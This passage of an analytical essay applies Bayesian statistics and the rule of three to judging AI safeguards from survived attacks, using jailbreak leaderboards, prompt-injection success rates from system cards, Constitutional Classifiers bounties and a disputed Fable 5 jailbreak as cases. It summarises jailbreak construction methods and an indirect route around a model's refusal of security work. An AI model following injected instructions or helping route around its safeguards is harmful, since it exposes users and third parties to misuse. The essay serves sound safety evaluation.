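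These findings come mostly from hypothetical choices, and real behavior may differ. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's earlier study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave. People watching a real storm approach have fresh information, which may outweigh their memory of the last one.

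*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory studies in which, over time, people saw a failed terrorist attack as less of a close call and perceived less risk of similar attacks. Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it. A long quiet period can justify some of this decline because it suggests that attacks are rare, but it gives no reason to think that the first attempt came less close to succeeding.

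### An attack is also news about the attackers

Even an easily stopped attack can be a reason to expect more harm, because it shows that somebody is attacking. The expected harm depends on how many attacks will come, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Surviving one attack lowers the owner's estimate of how likely each attack is to succeed, but it can raise the estimate of how many will come by a much larger factor.

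Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a criminal group is targeting it. If the group is targeting it, an attack comes in half of all months, and otherwise in one month in 100. The company also thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguard is weak. Each attack has a 50% chance of breaking a weak safeguard and no chance of breaking a robust one. Then an attack comes, and the safeguard holds.

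| | Before the attack | After it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group is targeting the company | 10% | 85% |
| Expected attacks in the next year | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Chance that any one attack succeeds | 25% | 17% |
| Expected successful attacks in the next year | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The company is right to trust its safeguard more, since the chance that it is weak has fallen from one half to one third. But if the company changes nothing, it should expect nearly five times as many successful attacks as it did before, so it would be wrong to conclude that its customers are safer than it thought.

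Surviving a very strong attack could outweigh the bad news. In this example, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same if this attack's break chance were about 0.93. How the attack ended matters too. If police arrest the whole group, the company can expect fewer attacks than it did at the start, but arresting only one member may leave the others free to try again.

This effect is larger when the attack is more surprising. A company whose chatbot faces thousands of jailbreak attempts a day learns almost nothing about their frequency from one more, so it can treat surviving it as evidence about its filter alone. If nobody was known to have attacked a safeguard before, such as the controls on a laboratory's stock of a dangerous virus, a single failed attempt could justify spending much more on protection, even if the controls stopped it easily.

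## From one survived attack to a long record of them

The owner of a popular chatbot may have thousands of survived attacks to interpret. With a record that long, it is more useful to estimate θ (theta), the unknown chance that the next attack succeeds, than to divide safeguards into robust and weak ones. Two categories are too crude because θ could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone has no idea what θ is and treats every value as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier to turn a record of 12 broken defenses into a base rate, follows from this assumption. After n attacks have all failed, the expected value of θ is 1/(n + 2), so one survived attack lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3.

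That seems like a large improvement, but it barely changes the outlook for a longer period. A safeguard survives k attacks with probability (1 − θ)^k, and the average of this over all values of θ is 1/(k + 1). By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving m more attacks after surviving n is therefore:

$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Before any attack, a safeguard's chance of surviving the next 100 is 1/101, or about 1%. After it survives one attack, its chance of surviving the next 100 rises to 2/102, or about 2%. A safeguard that fails against one attack in ten will usually survive a single attack but has almost no chance of surviving a hundred.

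Other starting beliefs lead to different answers. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that puts more weight on values of θ near 0 and 1. The doubter from the earlier examples might think there is a 5% chance that θ is exactly 0 and that all other values are equally likely.

| Starting belief | Estimate of θ, before and after one survival | Chance of surviving the next 100: before any attack | After one survival | After 100 survivals |
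|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50%, then 33% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 50%, then 25% | 6% | 11% | 71% |
| Doubter | 48%, then 30% | 6% | 11% | 92% |

One survival roughly doubles the chance of surviving the next 100 attacks under all three beliefs, but the chance is still low. After 100 survivals, the three people disagree a lot. The doubter is the most optimistic, because the long record has raised the doubter's probability that the safeguard cannot fail (θ = 0) from 5% to 84%, and the other two never allowed for that possibility.

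*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened, warns that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can lead to conflicting conclusions in this way. It recommends using any relevant information available instead. For a safeguard, that includes how comparable safeguards have fared.

### The rule of three

Someone who doesn't want to choose a starting belief can work out how high θ could be before the clean record becomes surprising. If "surprising" means a probability of 5% or less, the highest value that is still compatible with n survivals solves this equation:

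$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

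| Attacks survived in a row | 95% upper bound on θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After one survived attack, the bound still allows an attack that works 19 times out of 20. These figures come from the exact formula because the shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for short records, giving an impossible 300% for a single attack. In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne found that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound for records of three or more attacks.

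The bound means that if θ were any higher, a clean record of this length would have been unlikely. It does not mean that θ has a 95% chance of being lower. In Mayo's terms, surviving 59 independent attacks is a severe test of the claim that θ is below 5%. A person's final belief still depends on their initial belief. Someone who was 99% sure that θ was 6%, and otherwise thought it was 0, should still be 72% sure that it is 6% after the safeguard survives all 59 attacks.

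*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose filter A has survived all 10 of its attacks, while filter B has failed against 200 of 1,000. A buyer who compares the upper bound on A's failure rate, 26%, with B's measured failure rate, 20%, would choose B. But under the uniform starting belief, the best estimate of A's failure rate is about 8%, and there is a 91% chance that A is the better filter.

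*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the caution also grows when people combine several bounds. Suppose a company has ten filters that have each survived 59 attacks. The bound on the chance that the next attack breaks a given filter is 5%. Combining the ten bounds suggests that one more attack on every filter could have a 40% chance of breaking at least one of them. But if a round is one attack on every filter, the company has already seen 59 rounds without a break, and the same rule puts the bound for the next round at 5%.

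### What breaks the rule

The rule of three holds only if the attacks are independent and θ is the same for all of them, including the next one. Attacks on safeguards often don't meet these conditions.

Many attacks are variations on one another. If 299 attacks are ten ideas, each reworded about 30 times in ways that make no difference, the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Under the threshold model, repeating an attack adds no evidence.

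Attackers also learn from failure. A thief trying to open a padlock with 1,000 possible combinations can cross off each one that doesn't work, so each survived attack makes the next one more dangerous. After 999 failures, the rule of three gives the next attempt a chance of no more than 0.3%, but it is certain to succeed because only one combination is left. If the thief forgot every failed combination, each attempt would have a 0.1% chance, and the rule would work well.

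Even when neither problem arises, the next attacker may choose a target differently from earlier attackers. Suppose a filter covers 100 topics and blocks every attack on 99 of them but none on the last. If 59 attackers choose topics at random, there is a 55% chance that all of them fail. The 5% bound is then correct for another random attacker, whose true chance of success is 1%, but not for an attacker who has discovered the unprotected topic and will succeed every time.

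The owner can reduce this last problem by testing each topic separately, provided they know which divisions matter. An attacker might instead look for a weak spot in one language, file type or product version.

### What one survival adds under the most pessimistic belief

Some owners can say how confident they are in a safeguard but nothing more detailed. Suppose an owner is 50% confident that θ is no more than 1%, and has no opinion about how high θ might be otherwise. Many starting beliefs fit that statement, and a survived attack would change some of them much more than others.

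The most pessimistic prior puts θ at either exactly 1% or very slightly above it. A safeguard at the limit and one just above it survive attacks almost equally often, so the likelihood ratio of a survival is practically 1. The owner's confidence that θ is within the limit therefore stays at 50% after one survival. A longer record doesn't help either, because a pessimist can always choose a value of θ even closer to the limit.

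Hardly anyone believes that a bad safeguard is always a near miss, but the example shows that an owner whose confidence rises after a survived attack must have some opinion about how easily the attack would have broken a bad safeguard. That opinion is an estimate of the break chance, and the owner should be able to state and defend it.

An owner may care less about the 1% limit than about the chance that the next attack succeeds. Peter Bishop and colleagues studied this kind of forecast for safety-critical software in 2011. Their approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, takes a partial statement of belief, such as the owner's, and finds the starting belief that fits it and gives the worst forecast.

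Before any attack, the worst starting belief gives θ a 50% chance of being 1% and a 50% chance of being 100%, so the forecast is 50.5%. One survival rules out a θ of 100%, so that belief is no longer the worst. For an owner who has seen one survival, the worst starting belief has 59% in place of 100%, and the forecast falls to 18%. The next table continues the calculation and compares it with the uniform starting belief.

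| Attacks survived | Worst-case confidence that θ is at most 1% | Worst-case chance that the next attack succeeds | Same chance, uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.03% | 0.1% |

One survival therefore improves the forecast considerably but does not raise the owner's confidence in the limit. After one survival and after ten, the worst-case forecast is better than the uniform one, because the owner started with a 50% chance that the safeguard was very good. However, the worst-case forecast can never fall below 1%, because the owner never claimed that θ might be lower than that.

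*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against building in caution like this because it is "better to be candid than conservative." That is good advice for an owner choosing between two filters, since exaggerated caution about one can lead to the wrong choice. A regulator who doubts the owner's judgment has more reason to prefer the worst case, because it depends on a single number that the owner has to justify.

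Clean records also have a practical limit. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that, without other strong evidence, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same period again. The formula for the uniform belief gives the same result, since (n + 1)/(2n + 1) is close to one half for large n. Some safety requirements for aircraft software allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers would therefore need something like a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years, before the record alone made it believable that the software met such a requirement.

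The equivalent figures for a safeguard are less extreme but still discouraging. If an owner starts by treating every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the safeguard must survive about 19 million attacks without a failure before the owner can be 95% sure it will survive the next million. A large chatbot company might see that many attacks, but it could not assume the next million would be similar.

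### When a perfect record suggests a faulty test

A record can also be so consistent that further agreement weakens the conclusion. *Too Good to Be True* (2016), by Lachlan Gunn and colleagues, gives the example of a police line-up in which every witness picks the same suspect. Witnesses often make mistakes, so long agreement among them suggests that something about the line-up pointed them to the suspect. With even a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, confidence that the suspect is guilty begins to fall after a few identifications.

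The same thing can happen with survived attacks. Suppose a good safeguard stops 95% of attacks and a poor one stops 50%, and someone thinks the safeguard being tested is equally likely to be either. There is also a 1% chance that a fault in the test makes it record every attack as having failed.

| Recorded survivals, with no breaks | Confidence that the safeguard is good | Chance that the test is faulty |
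|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 3% |
| 50 | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 61% | 77% |
| 200 | 50% | 99.8% |

Confidence in the safeguard peaks after about ten survivals and then declines. Even a good safeguard would survive 100 attacks in a row only 0.6% of the time, so a faulty test is the more likely explanation. After 200 survivals, the person has learned that the test doesn't work, and their confidence in the safeguard is back to its starting level.

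If a good safeguard never failed, a perfect record would not be suspicious and confidence would not fall, but a possible fault in the test would still cap the likelihood ratio at 100. Testers can learn more by running the same test on a safeguard they know is weak than by running more attacks. If the test records breaks there, they can largely rule out a fault of this kind.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

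The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues includes such a comparison, because the team ran the same attacks on strong and weak models. They built their jailbreaks from 67 techniques, taken mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Each jailbreak used one of 23 core strategies to carry the harmful request and could include several additions, which gave more than 100 million valid combinations.

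The team drew 1,000 of these at random. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500, leaving out additions that seldom work in practice. Trying every jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so testing took place in three stages:

1. Each jailbreak faced eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It stayed in the running for a field if it worked on at least half of them.
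2. The remaining jailbreaks faced 24 new requests in that field and again had to work on half.
3. Those that passed faced the field's full set of 72 requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
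| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Expert guidance made jailbreaks much more likely to be universal. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both sets worked best in the same fields, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The costs in the last column are probably large overestimates for an attacker with that experience.

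The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages of the money spent per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. That estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five fields.

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so all of them received the same bound of over $14,200. A bound that comes from finding nothing depends largely on the size of the test, which was the same for every model. The equal bounds therefore don't show that the models' biological safeguards are equally strong. When the team repeated each undisguised request up to ten times, Grok 4.5 answered one of the 36 technical biology requests and the other three models answered none.

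### What the $14,200 bound allows

Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate the bound. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks is universal, then at most about 0.3% of all such jailbreaks are, with 95% confidence. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the result for Claude Fable 5 is compatible with up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks that anyone could build from the same 67 techniques.

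An attacker searching at random would need about 330 attempts on average to succeed, and the bound is an estimate of the average cost of that search. A lucky attacker could spend much less. If the true average were $14,200, someone with $1,420 would have about a 10% chance of success, and if fifty people spent $300 each, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

These figures also depend on how Timm and colleagues sampled the jailbreaks. They divided the 1,000 draws equally among the 23 core strategies, about 43 for each, and picked the additions at random, rather than sampling evenly from all 100 million combinations. If each strategy allows a similar number of combinations, the overall bound is still about 0.3%. If some allow far more than others, the bound applies only to jailbreaks drawn the same way, and the figure of 300,000 could be far off.

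Forty-three draws are also too few to support strong conclusions about one strategy. Up to 6.7% of the jailbreaks built on a single strategy could be universal. At that rate, an attacker who guessed the right strategy would need only about 15 attempts on average to find one. In the worst case, all jailbreaks that share a strategy succeed or fail together, so the test amounts to 23 trials and the upper bound rises to 12%.

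A few other features of the test also make the bound less reassuring:

- Because the graders missed nearly a quarter of successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.
- The human check on the graders included no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so nobody knows how often the graders miss successes on those models.
- According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back.
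- The test left out adaptive attacks, which account for most of the successes against Fable 5 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

The comparison between models is much stronger evidence than the bound. If Fable 5 were as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, each random jailbreak would have had a 1.8% chance of being universal, and the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent draws would have been about one in 80 million. That figure would be less extreme if the attacks were related, but 231 of the 500 expert-guided jailbreaks also worked on Gemini, and none worked on Fable 5. The rule of three can't convert the expert's result into a bound on all 100 million combinations, because the expert did not choose at random. The result is still good evidence that someone with these techniques and some experience will find Fable 5 far harder to break than Gemini.

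### Success rates after many attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates after one attempt and after many in their system cards, which are reports about new models. Most of these rates are for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

The fullest set of results is for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports its results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results for its successor, Opus 4.6, when operating a computer through a graphical interface. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of another Anthropic system card, covers Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for two newer models.

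| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 or 15 attempts | 100 or 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | | 78.6% (200) |
| Mythos Preview, 19 Gray Swan scenarios | 0.1% | | near zero (100) |
| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | | 5.5% (15) | |
| Opus 5, same test as Opus 4.8 | | 2.0% (15) | |

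The tests differ, so only the last two rows can be compared directly. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for this kind of attack.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Instead, the chance of success fell as cases survived more attempts. Among cases that survived the first attempt, it averaged about 3.9% for each of the next nine. Among those that survived ten, it averaged only about 0.65% for each of the next 90.

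The most likely reason is that some of the test's scenarios were much harder to attack than others, and the hard ones made up a growing share of those that survived. The pattern would look similar if attackers tried their best ideas first. In either case, surviving ten attempts was real evidence, because the next attempt was then about a seventh as likely to succeed as the first.

Of the cases that survived 10 attempts, 44% still failed within the next 90. Someone with a uniform starting belief would have expected about 89% to fail. That belief was too pessimistic here because it gave little weight to the possibility that many cases would be very hard to break.

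Opus 4.6 resisted attack much better in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the chance that another would succeed at no more than 1.5%. But attackers given 200 attempts through the graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time, and 57.1% of the time even with Anthropic's added safeguards. An attacker who can choose between the two settings has no reason to try the coding environment.

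Opus 5 did much better when browsing the web, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. For scenarios like these, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. At that rate, an agent that visited 100 web pages containing hidden instructions would have about a 90% chance of following the instructions on at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that.

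## Two cases: jailbreak tests and jailbreak reports on Claude models in 2025 and 2026

Two of Anthropic's safeguards have unusually full public histories. In early 2025 the company reported on a new kind of filter, which it had tested in a private bounty program and then opened to a public contest. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with later filters of the same kind. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak. In both cases, the reported jailbreak came after a long record without one.

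### The private bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that other models write based on a list of allowed and forbidden content.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find one technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

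Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate. The central figure was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six by that standard.

This was a fairly good test of whether one technique could unlock everything. The participants, who included experienced red-teamers, knew how the system worked and could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. They earned money by reporting successes, so few successes probably went unnoticed. However, an answer with half the detail was enough to earn the reward, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

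The result is much less impressive for narrower attacks. Willison (2025), a software developer, objected on his blog that a technique that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did reveal such gaps. Only four reports answered the hardest question, but more than 30 answered the easiest, and each of those was a failure of the filter against an attacker who needed only that answer.

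Sharma and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that making a weapon takes many steps. Under the strictest grading, the best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't find the missing answers elsewhere.

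One report described in the paper weakens the clean record further. It appeared at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let participants receive a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer. They did not count it against the filter. That is correct if the claim is about the filter, but a customer who relies on the whole system would have to count it as a break.

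The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that refuses that much will stop many attacks, but no company could sell a chatbot that used it. Sharma and colleagues described an improved version, which the bounty participants had not attacked. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

### What to believe before the public contest

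On February 3, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a filter of this kind. A reader who had just heard about the bounty could have used it to forecast the result.

The contestants ended up spending roughly 3,700 hours. If each hour of work counts as one attack and the reader starts with the uniform belief behind Laplace's rule, the chance that the safeguard survives another 3,700 hours after 4,720 clean ones is 4,721/8,421, or 56%. With the low estimate of 3,242 clean hours, it is 47%. The reader should therefore have thought a universal jailbreak about as likely as not.

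That forecast is based on the assumption that the two filters were equally strict. The public filter was presumably the improved version or something close to it, since both covered only chemical weapons. It would therefore have refused far fewer requests than the prototype, which was a good reason to expect that someone would break it.

The bounty was good evidence for the more modest claim that a universal jailbreak takes more than 1,000 hours of this kind of work, at least against the prototype. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 4,720 hours of attempts had about a 99% chance of breaking a filter that takes 1,000 hours to break on average, but only a 38% chance of breaking one that takes 10,000.

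The contest drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats with the model. The filter survived the first five days. On the last two days, four entrants got through all eight questions, and Sharma and colleagues judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. They considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes from question to question and required part of the answer to the last question.

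Finding one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours refutes the claim that nobody could find one, but is consistent with the 1,000-hour claim. The contestants also had some advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, though it could normally fix a weakness as soon as it noticed one.

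After five days, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that hundreds of people had failed to break its filter. It could not stop there, because it had fixed the end date beforehand and promised to report any successes. It had added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and the first success came three days later. The money may have attracted better attackers, or people may have just needed time to work through the questions.

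The grader probably missed few successful jailbreaks. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question, but most participants ran the grader again. Sharma and colleagues estimated that a better grading process would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four generations of the filter. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

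| Filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. It refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so this result, unlike the prototype's, comes from a filter that a company can use.

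The final version has the lowest rate, but it also faced the fewest attempts. If it were as weak as the two-stage filter, the chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be about 48%. If it were as weak as the last generation, the chance would be about 12%. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the last generation, and a filter with that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of showing none in 198,000 attempts. The final version may well be better, and participants had larger rewards for breaking it, but the count alone is modest evidence of improvement.

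In the bounty, no attack on the two-stage filter got answers to every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That result did not hold for expert red-teamers working outside the program, who found universal jailbreaks for the filter with substantial effort and automated tools. In 2026, an automated method also got past classifiers of this kind.

Cunningham and colleagues do not report that experts broke the final version. But given what happened to the two-stage filter, there is little reason to treat 1,736 hours of work by bounty participants as a test against experts.

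### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners but released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, 2026, with filters that send flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

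The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of the single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Those techniques were static attacks that Anthropic could have prepared for, so this result adds little to the evidence from the bounty.

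The announcement also mentioned that the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. That progress may be more informative than the thousand clean hours, because the institute has broken every system it tested. Suppose its testers make such progress on 60% of the filters they would break within a month, and on 10% of the others. Their progress would then multiply the odds that they would break this filter within a month by six.

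Three days later Anthropic issued a statement, which Davison (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*. The company said testing had totaled thousands of hours and repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it did not mention the institute's progress alongside that claim.

A popular product also faces far more than a thousand hours of attacks. Under the uniform belief, a filter that has survived 1,000 hours has only a 9% chance of holding if 10,000 users each spend an hour attacking it. Most users are weaker attackers than bounty hunters, so their hours should count for less, but a few will be much stronger.

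Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. The clean record was evidence that they were slow and expensive, but it could not show that Anthropic would catch an attacker who succeeded.

The meaning of "universal" had also changed. In the 2025 contest, it meant getting detailed answers to eight set questions. For Fable 5, it meant a technique that let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The hours from the 2025 and 2026 tests therefore can't be combined into one record, even though both tests support the statement "no universal jailbreak".

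### A jailbreak claim and a denial

Within two days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that persuading a model to continue after it has refused does not disable the separate filters, which guard against the most dangerous uses.

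This kind of break is hard to verify. Opus 4.8 takes over when a filter flags a request, so an alarming screenshot could show an answer from Opus 4.8, which would mean the filter worked. Anthropic can check its logs to see which model answered, but readers of the screenshots can't.

Both sides had an interest in being believed. Pliny's reputation depends on breaking new models, and Anthropic had just described these safeguards as its strongest. If a company would deny every mistaken claim and half of the correct ones, its denial only doubles the odds that a claim is mistaken. Anthropic's specific reasons deserve more weight than its denial, since an outside reviewer with access to the logs could check them.

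Press reports from the same week conflicted, so a reader who relied on headlines could have recorded either a break or a survived attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that outside research had found no way around the safeguards against hacking.

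### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers made the finding that led to the export controls. They gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers got it to work on the code in another way. They then turned its output into scripts through several manual steps.

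This description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and she wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the Trump administration also learned of the finding, including through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

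The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12. It barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

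The public case for the controls therefore rests mainly on claims by unnamed officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is accurate, the break was very broad. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no abilities particular to Mythos, because less capable models had found the same flaws in its tests. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

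This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The test used flaws that weaker models can find, so it had almost no chance of exposing Mythos-level help even if the technique could provide it. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, but Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't describe such a test.

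### The positions of the government, Anthropic and outside experts

The best argument for the government's position is that an attacker would have kept the technique secret and tried it on harder targets than Amazon's researchers did. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, so a gap in those filters could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's.

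The government had apparently trusted those filters a few days earlier. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release. Reversing that view after one report can be consistent, because a real break is stronger evidence than a survived test, but it requires care in establishing what the break achieved. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

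Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company had responded with "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic said the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. If the government acted partly because it had lost trust in Anthropic, the export controls are weak evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

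Anthropic's strongest argument was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a standard under which one justified a recall would stop nearly all new releases. WIRED reported in June that the government was demanding safeguards that were impossible to bypass. Testing could never prove that a filter meets this demand, though one minor jailbreak would disprove it. Other reporting suggested a more flexible attitude, though it also gave no testable condition. An Axios source quoted in Willison (2026) thought the matter might be resolved once "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

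Moussouris argued that Amazon had not found a bypass. A model has to recognize what is wrong with insecure code to help programmers repair it, so in her view nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse for people who defend software. That is a strong objection to blocking the behavior, but it doesn't show that the behavior is harmless. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws.

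Anthropic chose its reviewer, and a company rarely picks someone it expects to be hostile. Moussouris does have relevant experience, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee and work on international rules for exporting hacking tools. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Many of them use other models every day, so their signatures are good evidence that those models can do similar work, but hardly any evidence about what Amazon found.

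### Whether a severity scale would have settled the dispute

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria to get the level. They can raise it if they think the total understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

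If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known the technique is. The table applies the criteria to the Amazon finding, first as Anthropic described it and then as the officials did.

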